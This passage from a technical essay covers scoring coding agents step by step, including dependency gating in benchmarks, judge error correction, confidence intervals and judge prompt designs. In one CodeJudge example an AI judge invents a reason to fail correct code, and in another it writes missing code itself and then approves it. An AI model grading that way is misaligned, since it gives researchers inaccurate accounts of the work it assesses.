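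The stricter count is reasonable when the recorded dependencies are real. A chart of a model's results, for example, is worth little if the agent never trained the model. But in one of the 55 tasks, which is to generate images with hidden text, the requirement to make images that contain the word "FUTURE" depends on an earlier requirement that the images have 1080p resolution. An agent that hides the word correctly in smaller images therefore loses credit for both requirements, although the resolution has nothing to do with hiding the word.

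### SaaSBench's linked checks

*SaaSBench* (Ren, Zou and colleagues, 2026) applies prerequisites on a much larger scale. In each of its 30 tasks, a coding agent has to build and start a complete business application, such as a discussion forum or a billing system, from a requirements document. These documents average 4,363 lines. The graded steps are 5,370 nodes, connected by 6,167 prerequisite links.

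Most nodes run the application. Each node is a chain of small checks, such as logging in, sending a web request or looking up a row in the database. A node for a requirement like access control earns its points only if every check passes, while one for multi-part work earns points in proportion to the checks that pass. A language model judges only what fixed checks can't, such as page layout or how the code is organized. About one node in thirteen is judged this way, and these nodes account for 402 of the 18,196 checks. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, reads a short list of questions and the evidence, such as a screenshot, and returns a number of points.

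In the forum task, one node creates a discussion topic, and two others depend on it: replying to the topic and finding a topic through search. If creating the topic fails, the evaluation doesn't run the other two and labels them as skipped. A skipped node gets zero points, but its maximum still counts in the score's denominator. A candidate that fails the topic node therefore loses the points for all three nodes, just as if the other two had run and failed. Ren and colleagues write that skipping keeps a basic error from being penalized again at every later node, but their scoring formula doesn't have that effect. The label does improve the diagnosis, because it traces the loss to one cause.

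The gating condition is also quite loose. A node passes if it earns any points, so the dependents of a multi-part node run even if it passes only one check in five.

If a call to the judge fails, because the model is unavailable or returns something the script can't read, the node counts toward neither the points earned nor the points available. Suppose a candidate has earned 30 of 90 points on executed nodes and has one judged node left, worth 10 points. The candidate scores 38% if the judge gives that node 8 points, 30% if the judge gives it none, and 33% (30/90) if the call fails. This is fairer than treating a technical failure as a zero, but two candidates may then have scores based on different sets of nodes. Ren and colleagues log the excluded points, so a reader can at least see how many there were.

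Read literally, the rules also mean that anything that depends on a judged node would be skipped and given zero after a failed call. This is probably rare, since little else in an application depends on a model's judgment of its layout.

The best agent, Claude Opus 4.7 in the Claude Code framework, scored 20.68%. In a sample of 480 parts of the generated applications, 63.5% belonged to software that never ran stably. So the low scores mostly reflect failures in setting up the application, and they don't measure how much correct code was behind those failures. PaperBench would have given some credit for that code. The better approach depends on whether the score should measure correct code or working software.

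SaaSBench has a safeguard that Hsu and colleagues do not report for their steps. It bases each task on an existing open-source application, runs the checks on that application, and revises the task until the application passes, with some tolerance on judged nodes. A step that a known working program fails is probably a bad step, so this test finds it before any candidate loses points.

### How well models write the steps

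Experts wrote PaperBench's trees, and researchers built SaaSBench's nodes with a coding assistant. In the Group Think evaluation, a model divided the task by itself. The most direct evidence on whether models divide programming tasks well comes from *One Step at a Time* (Birillo, Vlasov and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system that gives hints to students learning the programming language Kotlin. The system has a language model divide the exercise into subgoals, then uses them to suggest one small change at a time.

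Four experts checked the subgoals against eight criteria, with at least two experts for each exercise. They began with all 50 exercises in a beginners' course. For most criteria, over 70% of the lists were acceptable, but three criteria had much lower rates:

| Criterion | First round, 50 exercises | Second round, 16 exercises |
|---|---|---|
| Subgoals name specific actions | 38% | 75% |
| All subgoals are about coding | 52% | 81% |
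| No misleading information, such as functions that don't exist | 58% | Slightly higher |

The model sometimes merged several logical steps into one, and it also padded lists with items such as running the solution. Part of the padding came from the prompt, in which Birillo and colleagues had asked for at least six subgoals because the model's steps were otherwise too broad. On easy exercises, the model met that minimum by adding advice such as reading the task carefully. The researchers then explained in the prompt what a subgoal is and had the model label the items that involved no code, so that a script could remove them.

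The improvement in the second round is encouraging but uncertain, since 75% is only 12 of 16 exercises, all from the same course the researchers had used to find the problems. The experts also assessed lists from GPT-3.5, which is far weaker than current models, so the percentages are a poor guide to current performance. Hints also have a different purpose from graded steps. "Create a variable" is a good hint, but as a graded step it would penalize a correct program that doesn't need the variable.

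In early 2025, Starace and colleagues found that o1 could not write a reliable PaperBench rubric from start to finish, even after much work on the prompt, and that reviewing and correcting a model's draft was also difficult. By August 2026, Falck, Sabri and colleagues were using Claude Opus 4.7 to write rubrics for 310 tasks in which an agent replicates one figure from a paper. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026), they report that the resulting scores agree with human experts' assessments. Their model had an easier job because it did not have to divide a paper into hundreds of leaves. Every rubric has the same five headings, such as whether the experiment tests what the paper describes, and the model only had to adapt them to the task.

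More recent models rarely omit criteria that experts consider important, but they add many others. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, compared model-written criteria with those of the people who maintain the software. The generated lists covered 90.9% of the maintainers' 242 criteria, while the maintainers' lists covered only 59.8% of the 361 generated ones. Experts who later read the generated lists often agreed with the extra items, and 76 of the 137 criteria that the maintainers' lists lacked were routine checks that reviewers often leave unstated. But each added criterion takes up part of the score, so a program that gets the routine parts right will score higher on the longer list.

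A poor list of criteria can make a judge less accurate than having no list. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites an experiment with GPT-4o on JudgeBench, a test for judge models. Its accuracy fell from 55.6% without a rubric to 42.9% with rubrics that a model had written without special guidance.

One precaution is to limit how much of the solution the model sees. Birillo and colleagues gave their model the names and inputs of the functions in the course author's solution, but not the code inside them, so that it wouldn't treat the author's approach as required. Falck and colleagues hid the original figure from the model that wrote the rubric, so that the rubric wouldn't require particular axis ranges or exact values. Hsu and colleagues instead took the steps from the reference solution, which made GPT-4o's way of organizing the program part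 of the standard.

The other precaution is to write the list once and keep it. In *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026) take their criteria from a model that has explored the existing code, and they warn that raw scores are comparable only between candidates graded with the same rubric. The student candidate scored from 0.57 to 0.71 under three descriptions of the same work, a spread that could easily exceed the difference between two models.

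## How marks become a score, and what judge errors do to it

The student candidate has three steps marked done, one marked partial and one missing. To turn these marks into a score, a researcher has to decide what a partial mark is worth. If it earns a fraction w of a full step, the coverage score is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{done} + w \times \text{partial}}{\text{all steps}}$$

The candidate scores 0.6 if w is 0, 0.7 if w is 0.5, and 0.8 if w is 1. With w = 0, the score is the share of correct steps, which is how Hsu and colleagues define coverage. With w = 1, any relevant code earns full credit, so the score is the share of steps the candidate attempted.

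The choice of w can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that system A completes 50% of its steps and partly completes another 40%, while system B completes 60% and never starts the rest. B leads by 0.6 to 0.5 if w is 0, they tie if w is 0.25, and A leads by 0.7 to 0.6 if w is 0.5. No value of w suits every purpose, so it helps to publish the shares of done, partial and missing steps as well as the score.

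### Weights and trees

If some steps matter more than others, the score is the sum of each step's credit (1, w or 0) times its weight, divided by the total weight. For example, if the averaging step counts double, the student candidate's score with w = 0 falls from 0.6 to 3/6 = 0.5, because its partial mark is on that step.

In a tree like those of Starace and colleagues, each parent's score is the weighted average of its children's scores. The tree below is for the student report, with w = 0.5 and invented weights: 3 for the calculation branch, 1 for the report branch, and equal weights for the steps within each branch.

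| Branch | Step | Credit | Share of the total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | Average | 0.5 | 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375 |
| Calculation | Letter grade | 1 | 0.375 |
| Report | Format | 1 | 1/4 × 1/3 = 0.083 |
| Report | Combine | 1 | 0.083 |
| Report | Print | 0 | 0.083 |

The calculation branch scores 0.75 and the report branch 0.67, so the program scores (3 × 0.75 + 0.67)/4 = 0.73. The tree sets the weight of each step (last column). The missing print step lowers the score by 0.083 in the tree and by 0.2 in the flat list. Adding a sixth step under the report branch would reduce the weight of the other report steps but not of the calculation steps.

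When programs differ in length, the combined score also depends on whether programs or steps are weighted equally. Suppose one program has all 5 of its steps done and another has 5 of 20. Weighting the programs equally gives an average score of (1 + 0.25)/2 = 0.625, while weighting the steps equally gives 10/25 = 0.4.

### Average coverage and working programs

A reader can't tell from an average coverage of 0.8 how many programs are complete. Each row of this table describes ten invented five-step programs, with w = 0.

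| Ten programs | Average coverage | Complete programs |
|---|---|---|
| All have four steps done | 0.8 | 0 |
| Five have five steps done, five have three | 0.8 | 5 |
| Eight have five steps done, two have none | 0.8 | 8 |

A user who needs working software would much prefer the third group, but a programmer who plans to finish the code by hand might prefer the first.

The average does limit how many programs can be incomplete. An incomplete five-step program loses at least 0.2. If ten five-step programs average 0.9, they lose 1.0 in total, so at most five are incomplete. The limit is weaker for longer tasks. Twenty-step programs can average 0.95 even if none is complete, because each may be missing only one step.

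### How judge errors shift the score

So far the marks have been correct. To see what happens when some are wrong, take the simplest case, in which a step either gets credit or doesn't. Three numbers describe the situation:

- c is the true share of correct steps.
- s is the judge's recall, the chance that it credits a correct step. Statisticians also call it sensitivity.
- t is the chance that the judge refuses credit for a wrong step, known as specificity.

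A step can get credit in two ways. It can be correct and credited, which happens with probability cs, or it can be wrong and credited anyway, which happens with probability (1 − c)(1 − t). The expected observed share is the sum:

$$o = cs + (1-c)(1-t)$$

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, illustrate this formula with a hypothetical judge that has s = 0.9 and t = 0.7. Such a judge would produce these scores:

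| True share | Correct and credited | Wrong but credited | Observed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| 0.75 | 0.675 | 0.075 | 0.75 |
| 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.06 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.90 |

The judge credits some wrong steps and misses some correct ones, so weak programs, which have many wrong steps, score too high, and strong programs, which have few, score too low. The two errors cancel when the true share of correct steps is (1 − t)/(2 − s − t), which is 0.75 for this judge.

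Judge errors also shrink the differences between programs. The formula multiplies every difference by s + t − 1, here 0.6, so true shares of 0.4 and 0.8, which are 0.4 apart, become observed shares only 0.24 apart. Grading more programs doesn't help, because the average still converges to the wrong value.

The number of complete programs is even more sensitive to judge errors. If this judge's errors are independent, it credits all five steps in 59% (0.9⁵) of fully correct five-step programs and in about 20% (0.9⁴ × 0.3) of five-step programs with one wrong step.

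### Correcting the score

If s and t are known, one can solve the formula for c:

$$c = \frac{o + t - 1}{s + t - 1}$$

The Rogan–Gladen correction changes an observed score of 0.54 to (0.54 + 0.7 − 1)/0.6 = 0.4, and 0.78 to 0.8. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. To apply it to a judge, researchers need steps with reliable labels, from people or from executed tests. They run the judge on those steps and count how often it credits the correct ones and rejects the wrong ones.

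The correction fails if s + t = 1, because the denominator is zero. Such a judge is equally likely to credit a correct step and a wrong one, so its marks contain no information about correctness. If s + t is only slightly above 1, the correction greatly magnifies small errors. With s = 0.6 and t = 0.5, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of 0.02 in the observed share becomes an error of 0.2 in the corrected share. The corrected share can also be negative. With s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, an observed share of 0.25 gives −0.08, which one would normally report as 0.

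Even with a better judge, s and t are only estimates, and their errors carry over to the result. Lee and colleagues calculate that for s = 0.9, t = 0.7 and an observed share of 0.3, about 200 labels give a 95% confidence interval narrower than 0.1. This is an easy case because these values imply a true share of 0, so the part of the interval below zero is cut off. For a true share of 0.4, 200 labels split equally between correct and wrong steps give an interval from about 0.30 to 0.50, even if the judge marks an unlimited number of steps.

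Researchers could instead skip the judge and average the human labels. Lee and colleagues worked out when the corrected score is more precise than that average. If s and t are equal, both must exceed about 0.85, and even then the correction helps only when the true share is in a range around 0.5. They tested seven judge models on votes from Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on an easier set of comparisons. The correction's main advantage is that researchers can reuse one labelled set for many systems, provided the judge's error rates are the same on all of them.

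### When judge errors reverse a ranking

If s and t are the same for two systems, and s + t is above 1, the better system still has the higher expected score. If the rates differ between systems, the better one may not score higher. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a judge rejects 80% of wrong steps from either system. It credits 95% of the first system's correct steps but only 75% of the second's, perhaps because the second writes correct code in an unusual style.

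| | First system | Second system |
|---|---|---|
| True share | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| s | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| t | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Observed share | 0.57 + 0.08 = 0.65 | 0.525 + 0.06 = 0.585 |
| Corrected with the first system's rates | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Corrected with each system's own rates | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The second system is better by 0.10 but appears worse by 0.065. Correcting both scores with the first system's rates widens that apparent deficit to 0.087. A shared correction with s + t above 1 cannot fix a reversed ranking, because it multiplies every gap by the same positive factor, which preserves the order.

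*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar result with real data. It compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on multiple-choice biology questions. The judge, Mistral Large, read each model's reasoning without the final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. It accepted 99% of Qwen's correct responses but only 75% of Gemma's. Gemma was ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the judge's raw marks put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting the marks with judge error rates measured on Qwen alone put Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Using separate rates for each model removed this false confidence, but the resulting interval, from −64 to +53 points, was too wide to be useful.

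Fiedler recommends measuring s + t − 1 separately for each system before using the same correction for them, but finding no clear difference doesn't prove that a shared correction is safe. On mathematics questions, the interval for the difference in s + t − 1 included zero, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind the other model when the two were practically tied.

Lee and colleagues corrected for judge errors separately for each system when they ranked six chatbots by how often users preferred them. They tested the correction on 100 random splits of the data, using 10% of the comparisons to estimate the error rates. Gemini 3 Flash's raw marks never reproduced the full human ranking, while its corrected marks did so in 37% of splits. For GPT-4.1, a better judge, the correction lowered this share from 86% to 46%, because errors in the estimated error rates distorted the ranking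 more than the judge's bias did. With 40% of the comparisons used for estimation, the correction raised the share from 61% to 75%.

In step-by-step grading, t can differ between systems even if the judge treats them identically. A judge will rarely credit a step that has no code, but it may well credit a wrong function that looks right. Suppose it rejects 99% of absent steps and 60% of wrong functions. If three quarters of one system's failures are absent steps and the rest are wrong functions, its t is 0.89. If another system has the reverse mix, its t is 0.70. With half of all steps correct and s = 0.9 for both, the first system scores 0.50 and the second 0.60, because the second more often writes wrong code where the first writes nothing.

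### Three marks instead of two

Keeping partial and missing separate lets us account for this. Two error rates are no longer enough, because the judge can mark any step as done, partial or missing, whichever of the three it really is. A 3 × 3 confusion table lists the nine probabilities. The values here are invented.

| True state | Marked done | Marked partial | Marked missing |
|---|---|---|---|
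| Done | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Partial | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Missing | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.90 |

Suppose 50% of the steps are truly done, 30% partial and 20% missing. The expected share marked done is 0.5 × 0.90 + 0.3 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 0.02 = 0.544. The same calculation for the other two columns gives 0.236 marked partial and 0.220 marked missing.

The effect on the coverage score depends on w:

| w | True score | Observed score |
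|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.544 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.662 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.780 |

With w = 0, the main problem is that the judge marks partial steps as done. With w = 1, that mistake doesn't affect the score, since both marks earn full credit. The score is then slightly too low because the judge overlooks some code altogether.

As before, the three sums give equations with the true shares as unknowns, and solving them recovers 50%, 30% and 20%. In matrix terms, this means multiplying the observed shares by the inverse of the confusion table, with the true states as columns. The correction fails if the table has no inverse, for example if the judge treats partial and missing steps exactly alike.

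Lee and colleagues tried the method on simulated review scores with six categories and a judge that avoided extreme scores. Of 1,000 items, 250 belonged in the "weak accept" category, but the judge put an average of 312 there. The correction, based on 200 labelled items, reduced this average to 265 but raised its standard error from 2.4 to 11.8 items.

A 3 × 3 table needs less data than a 6 × 6 one, but it still has six independent rates to estimate, compared with two for done-or-not marks. The rates for rare marks are the hardest to estimate. If only 5% of steps are partial, a random sample of 200 steps contains about ten partial ones, too few to estimate how the judge marks them. Lee and colleagues suggest merging rare categories, but if partial is merged with missing, t again depends on how a system fails.

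### Why steps are not independent observations

All of these intervals treat steps as independent, but steps from the same program tend to fail together. An error in the reference solution can also affect the marks for every candidate on that task. So 200 steps from 40 tasks give less information about a system than 200 steps from 200 tasks.

Suppose 80% of those 200 steps are done. If the steps were independent, the standard error would be √(0.8 × 0.2/200) = 0.028. If all five steps of a task always succeeded or failed together, there would be only 40 independent observations, and the standard error would be 0.063. The actual standard error is somewhere between these two values.

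Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured this effect on reading tests where several questions refer to the same passage. On DROP, the standard error was 0.44 points when he treated the questions as independent and 1.34 points when he allowed for the shared passages. On RACE-H, the difference was only about 10%. Steps of one program probably depend on one another at least as much as questions about one passage do, since later steps often use the results of earlier ones.

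A simple way to allow for this is to resample whole tasks, which is a version of the bootstrap. With 40 tasks, a script draws 40 at random, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps all the steps and repeated runs of each drawn task together and computes the average coverage. It does this thousands of times and takes the middle 95% of the averages as the interval. The Python library *evalci* (2026) has a function for this. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for simple averages over many questions, where a formula is enough. But it is convenient for weighted trees and corrected scores, because the script repeats the whole calculation on each draw.

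When comparing two systems on the same tasks, the script should resample the tasks and use both systems' scores for each task drawn. Hard tasks lower both scores, and much of that shared variation cancels in the difference. If the two systems' task scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the difference compared with drawing tasks separately for each system. If the scores are corrected for judge errors, the script should also resample the labelled steps, because the error rates estimated from them are uncertain too. Fiedler resampled the labelled and unlabelled questions separately, 10,000 times each.

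The bootstrap is less reliable with few tasks. In the extreme case where a system gets every step of ten tasks right, every resample has a coverage of 1 and the interval has zero width. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova simulated small benchmarks and found that both bootstrap intervals and the usual formula-based ones were too narrow. When questions came in groups, the only method that was reliable at every sample size was a Bayesian model in which each group's success rate varies around an overall rate.

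Hsu and colleagues' error bars, which cover only repeated runs, don't show how different the curves might be with other programming problems.

### Combining a few human labels with many judge marks

Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the judge's average directly instead of estimating s and t. It measures how far the judge's average is off on a small labelled sample and adjusts the average on the large sample by that amount.

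Suppose a judge grades 400 programs from one system and their average coverage is 0.72. People then grade a random 40 of these programs, and their average is 0.64, compared with the judge's 0.70 for the same 40. The judge's average was 0.06 too high on this sample, so the corrected estimate of the system's average coverage is 0.72 − 0.06 = 0.66.

This calculation uses whole-program scores, so it needs no special treatment for partial marks, weights or trees. It also needs none for dependent steps if each program comes from a different task. For code, some of the labels could come from running tests.

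A refinement called PPI++ adds a factor λ that controls how much the judge's marks count:

$$\text{estimate} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{j}_{\text{all}} - \bar{j}_{\text{labelled}})$$

Here h̄ is the human average on the labelled programs, and the two j̄ terms are the judge's averages on the unlabelled programs (or roughly all programs, if few are labelled) and on the labelled ones. The example gives 0.66 again with λ = 1 and 0.65 with λ = 0.5. With λ = 0, the judge's marks don't affect the estimate. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) notes that any λ fixed in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even with a biased judge, and that a suitable λ makes the estimate at least as precise as the human labels alone.

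The gain in precision depends on the judge. The table compares the methods for the judge with s = 0.9 and t = 0.7, using the variance formulas in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). It assumes 200 independent labelled steps chosen at random, unlimited judge marks, and a true share of 0.4.

| Method | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen correction | ±0.093 |
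| Human labels alone | ±0.068 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | ±0.062 |
| PPI++, best λ (0.58) | ±0.055 |

With the best λ, even an unlimited number of judge marks helps only about as much as 100 extra human labels would.

Weaker judges help less. Chen and colleagues tested the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes per pair of models, using 10% of the votes as labels. The 90% intervals were 0.76 to 0.96 wide for Rogan–Gladen, which covers most of the possible range, and 0.27 to 0.30 wide for PPI++. But a plain average of those 41 to 49 human votes would have an interval roughly 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so the judges apparently saved no labelling. In Fiedler's biology comparison, PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the gap at 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true gap of 4.8.

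One way to handle a weak judge is to use only some of its marks. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) describes a classifier that predicts where a judge will agree with people, so that only those marks enter the estimate. The paper's judge, GPT-5.2, agreed with about 68% of human preferences overall.

Prediction-powered inference needs fresh labels for each system. Suppose the labelled set comes from a strong system with a true share of 0.8, and the judge gives it 0.78, so the judge seems 0.02 too strict. If a weak system has a true share of 0.4 and an observed share of 0.54, adding 0.02 gives 0.56, which is further from the truth than the raw score. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives 0.4 here, because s and t are the same for both systems.

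The labelled programs also must be a random sample. If people mainly check programs whose marks look suspicious, the judge will seem worse than it is. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most methods of this kind assume a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier labels, although some newer ones let researchers choose what to label next as results come in.

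## How the judge compares code with the reference solution

A better prompt can prevent some judge errors. Hsu and colleagues prompt their judge to compare each function with the reference solution but don't specify which differences matter. Other researchers' designs range from a single progress score to a list of properties taken from the reference.

### One number for overall progress

Ambati, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *Socratic Students*, trained small models to ask a stronger model for help with problems they couldn't solve alone. To see how much each exchange helped, they gave a judge, Qwen-72B, the problem, its correct ("gold") solution, and the student model's latest question and reasoning. The judge returned a progress score from 0 to 1 and a justification of at most 30 words. Their prompt for code defines five points on the scale and allows values in between:

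| Score | State of the code |
|---|---|
| 0 | Unrelated to the task, entirely wrong, or unable to compile |
| 0.25 | Some structure or variables in place, but no core logic |
| 0.5 | Main idea partly right, with important parts wrong or absent |
| 0.75 | Mostly right, apart from small mistakes, syntax errors or edge cases |
| 1 | Fully correct |

These definitions leave a lot to the judge's interpretation. The student candidate crashes on Diana's empty list and never prints the report. It would score 0.75 if the judge treats both faults as small, but 0.5 if it treats printing as an important part of the task. The rules on syntax also conflict. Code that doesn't compile scores 0, but the judge should ignore small syntax errors if the intended logic is clear. A nearly finished program with one missing colon could therefore score 0 or well above 0.75.

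Scoring with a single number requires no list of steps and very little output. But a person who disagrees with a score of 0.62 can't tell which function lowered the score unless the justification mentions it. Ambati and colleagues plotted progress scores only for mathematics and did not compare them with human ratings.

Overall ratings can also be unstable. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judge models on single responses without a reference. The ratings changed between runs and bunched near the top of the scale, apparently because most responses look good in isolation. A reference solution gives the judge something to compare with, which may reduce the bunching.

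### Analysis before the verdict

CodeJudge (Tong and Zhang, 2024) calls a model twice. In the first call, the model reads the task, the candidate code and optionally the reference, then writes an analysis of what the task requires and which requirements the code fails to meet. In the second, it reads only the analysis and answers yes or no. Tong and Zhang compared this method with two simpler prompts, using GPT-3.5 as the judge and including the reference each time. The table gives the percentage of verdicts that matched the results of running tests.

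| Prompt | HumanEval-X | APPS | BigCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate yes or no | 76.0 | 52.7 | 65.8 |
| Rating from 0 to 4 (ICE-Score) | 70.9 | 60.0 | 66.9 |
| Analysis, then verdict | 80.6 | 68.3 | 74.6 |

HumanEval-X is HumanEval in several programming languages, the APPS sample has 100 competition problems, and the BigCodeBench tasks involve calls to many software libraries. The judge did better on all three when it wrote an analysis first, which is a reason to doubt the Group Think format, where the judge cannot reason before each mark.

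More reasoning did not always make the judge more accurate. When Tong and Zhang added a general instruction to think step by step, accuracy on HumanEval-X fell from 81.6% to 78.6%. In one example, the judge declared that a correct function did not meet the requirements, then made up the reason that the code ignored how often each number occurred. In another, the judge was given an empty function, wrote the missing code itself, and then approved it. CodeJudge's analysis prompt forbids the judge from writing corrected versions of the code.

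The version of CodeJudge that scored the letter-sorting programs has the judge list errors and deducts 5 points out of 100 for an unhandled edge case, 50 for a logic error, and 100 for an undefined name or incomplete code. The student candidate loses 5 points for not handling Diana. If the judge calls the missing print statement a logic error, the score is 0.45, and if it calls the program incomplete, the score is 0. Tong and Zhang chose these deductions using 32 HumanEval tasks, which are short functions. The deductions suit longer programs less well, because one missing part brings the score to 0 even when the rest of the program is correct.

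Tong and Zhang also examined 600 wrong verdicts by hand. In 53% the judge misread the code's logic, in 26% it misidentified the requirements, and in 21% it required error handling that the task didn't need. A reference solution can help with the last two problems because it shows what the code has to do and which checks it can omit. It should help less with misread logic, because the judge still has to work out what the candidate code does.

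### Several strategies combined

*An LLM-as-Judge Metric for Bridging the Gap with Human Evaluation* (Zhou, Kim and colleagues, 2025) presents SWE-Judge, later renamed SE-Jury, a system that combines five prompts. Each prompt produces a score from 0 to 100.

| Strategy | What the judge does |
|---|---|
| Direct rating | Rates the candidate, with or without the reference |
| Second look | Reviews the reasons for the direct rating and adjusts the score |
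| Equivalence | Decides how far the candidate and the reference behave alike |
| Imagined tests | Writes tests, then predicts whether the candidate would pass them |
| Key properties | Lists what makes the reference correct, then checks the candidate for those properties |

The strategies fail in different ways. In the second look, the judge can withdraw a false complaint but is unlikely to find a bug it missed the first time, because it may only review its earlier score and reasons. The imagined tests depend on the judge tracing the code correctly, since the code isn't run. Checking key properties is the closest to step-by-step grading, and how well it works depends on whether the listed properties describe results or just how the reference produces them.

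SE-Jury averages the scores from a team of two or more strategies. There are 57 possible teams, counting the direct rating with and without the reference as two strategies. For each dataset, Zhou and colleagues tried every team on ten samples with human scores and kept the one whose scores correlated best with them. GPT-4o mini was the judge. The table shows Kendall rank correlations with human scores.

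| Data | ICE-Score | All strategies averaged | Selected team |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa (short Python snippets) | 0.593 | 0.578 | 0.603 |
| Card2Code (code for game cards) | 0.588 | 0.698 | 0.704 |
| APR-Assess (bug fixes) | 0.421 | 0.610 | 0.775 |

On the CoNaLa snippets, all the strategies together did slightly worse than ICE-Score's single rating, and the selected team barely beat it. The gains were much larger on bug fixes. But ten samples are very few for choosing among 57 teams, so a different ten might have led to a different choice.

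### One call for all steps or one call per step

The judge can mark all the steps in one call, as in the Group Think evaluation, or each step in a separate call. Suppose the task and reference take up 1,000 tokens, the candidate has 4,000 tokens and five steps, and output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens. In the table, each explanation is 100 tokens long, and costs are given as multiples of the price of one input token.

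| Design | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call, marked copy of the candidate | 5,000 | 4,000 | 25,000 |
| One call, list of five marks with explanations | 5,000 | 500 | 7,500 |
| Five calls, one mark with an explanation each | 25,000 | 500 | 27,500 |

Separate calls therefore cost about as much as the marked copy. They can cost much less if the provider caches text that several calls share, but the shared text must come first in the prompt and the question about the step last. To get a coverage curve from a list of marks, researchers would also need the judge to quote the line where each step ends.

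Showing the judge the whole candidate and asking about one step is safer than sending only the code for that step. Sending less code would save more tokens, but the judge could then miss a helper function or a later line that changes the result.

In a single call, the judge can see its earlier marks when it chooses the next one. This could help in the student report, where the combining function crashes only because the averaging function does. A judge that has already marked the average as partial can avoid penalizing the same fault again. But if the judge misreads the data structure at step 1, it may repeat the mistake in all five marks, much like the CodeJudge example in which the judge invented evidence for its opening claim. With separate calls, the judge reads the code afresh each time.

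*Parallel Prefix Verification for Speculative Generation* (Yao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to get independent verdicts with little more computation than one call. Its system, PARSE, speeds up text generation. A small model drafts a full answer. A large model judges the first 40 tokens of the draft, the first 80, and so on, to find where the draft goes wrong, and continues from there.

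Yao and colleagues process the draft once and append a verdict request for each cut-off point, because a separate call for each of these partial drafts would be slow. They restrict the model's attention, the mechanism by which it draws on earlier text, so that each request has access to the draft up to its own cut-off point but not to the other requests. For a draft of 400 tokens and ten requests of 20 tokens each, the model processes 600 tokens instead of 2,400, leaving aside the question and instructions.

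The same method could ask about five steps independently in one pass. However, it requires control over the software that runs the model, which commercial services rarely offer, and each verdict is a single word without any reasoning. Yao and colleagues get more information from that word by using the probabilities the model assigns to the two possible answers:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{P(\text{Correct})}{P(\text{Correct}) + P(\text{Incorrect})}$$

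On three multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3-235B caught only 60% to 70% of wrong drafts when the more likely word counted as its verdict. When only drafts with a confidence of at least 0.997 were accepted, it caught nearly all the wrong ones, while the share of rejected drafts that were wrong stayed about the same. The right threshold depends on the model. For complete drafts, the threshold was 0.998 with Qwen and 0.95 with GLM-4.7. In step-by-step grading, researchers could use this confidence to choose which DONE marks a person should check.

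### Unfinished code

Suppose the text of the student candidate stops partway through the letter-grade function, just after the line that returns a B. The averaging function is complete and everything in the letter-grade function is correct so far. Three designs would treat this program very differently:

| Design | Likely result |
|---|---|
| CodeJudge's list of errors | Score of 0, because the code is incomplete |
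| PARSE's judge of partial answers | Correct, because the visible code has no clear error |
| Step-by-step marks | Partial for steps 1 and 2, missing for steps 3 to 5 |

PARSE requires knowing whether the draft contains an error yet, while coverage measures how much of the task is done. A progress measure has to separate wrong code, which needs repair, from missing code, which may still be written. For example, CodeJudge treats a call to an undefined function as a fatal error, but in an unfinished program that function may be defined later, and in Group Think another thread may be writing it.

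Under PARSE's prompt for partial code, the judge considers only the visible part and must not penalize missing code at the end, a different algorithm or different library calls. It should answer "Correct" unless there is no relevant code or a clear bug would produce wrong results "on any input". If "any input" means every input, the averaging function passes, since it works for three of the four students.

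This leniency makes sense for PARSE, where the large model has to rewrite any good code that the judge rejects. For complete programs, Yao and colleagues even tell the judge to accept code with edge-case problems. On MBPP+, a set of short Python problems, PARSE solved 74.6%, compared with 66.9% for the small model and 79.9% for the large one, so the judge evidently accepted some wrong drafts. On HumanEval+, PARSE solved 87.2%, more than the large model's 83.5%. A grader this lenient would give credit to a lot of wrong code.

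Distinguishing missing code from wrong code is still worthwhile. The judge could use a fourth mark, "wrong", for a function that is complete but faulty, and keep "partial" for code that is right so far but unfinished. If neither mark earns credit, the score stays the same, but a reader can see whether the program needs more code or corrections.

### The case for and against showing the reference

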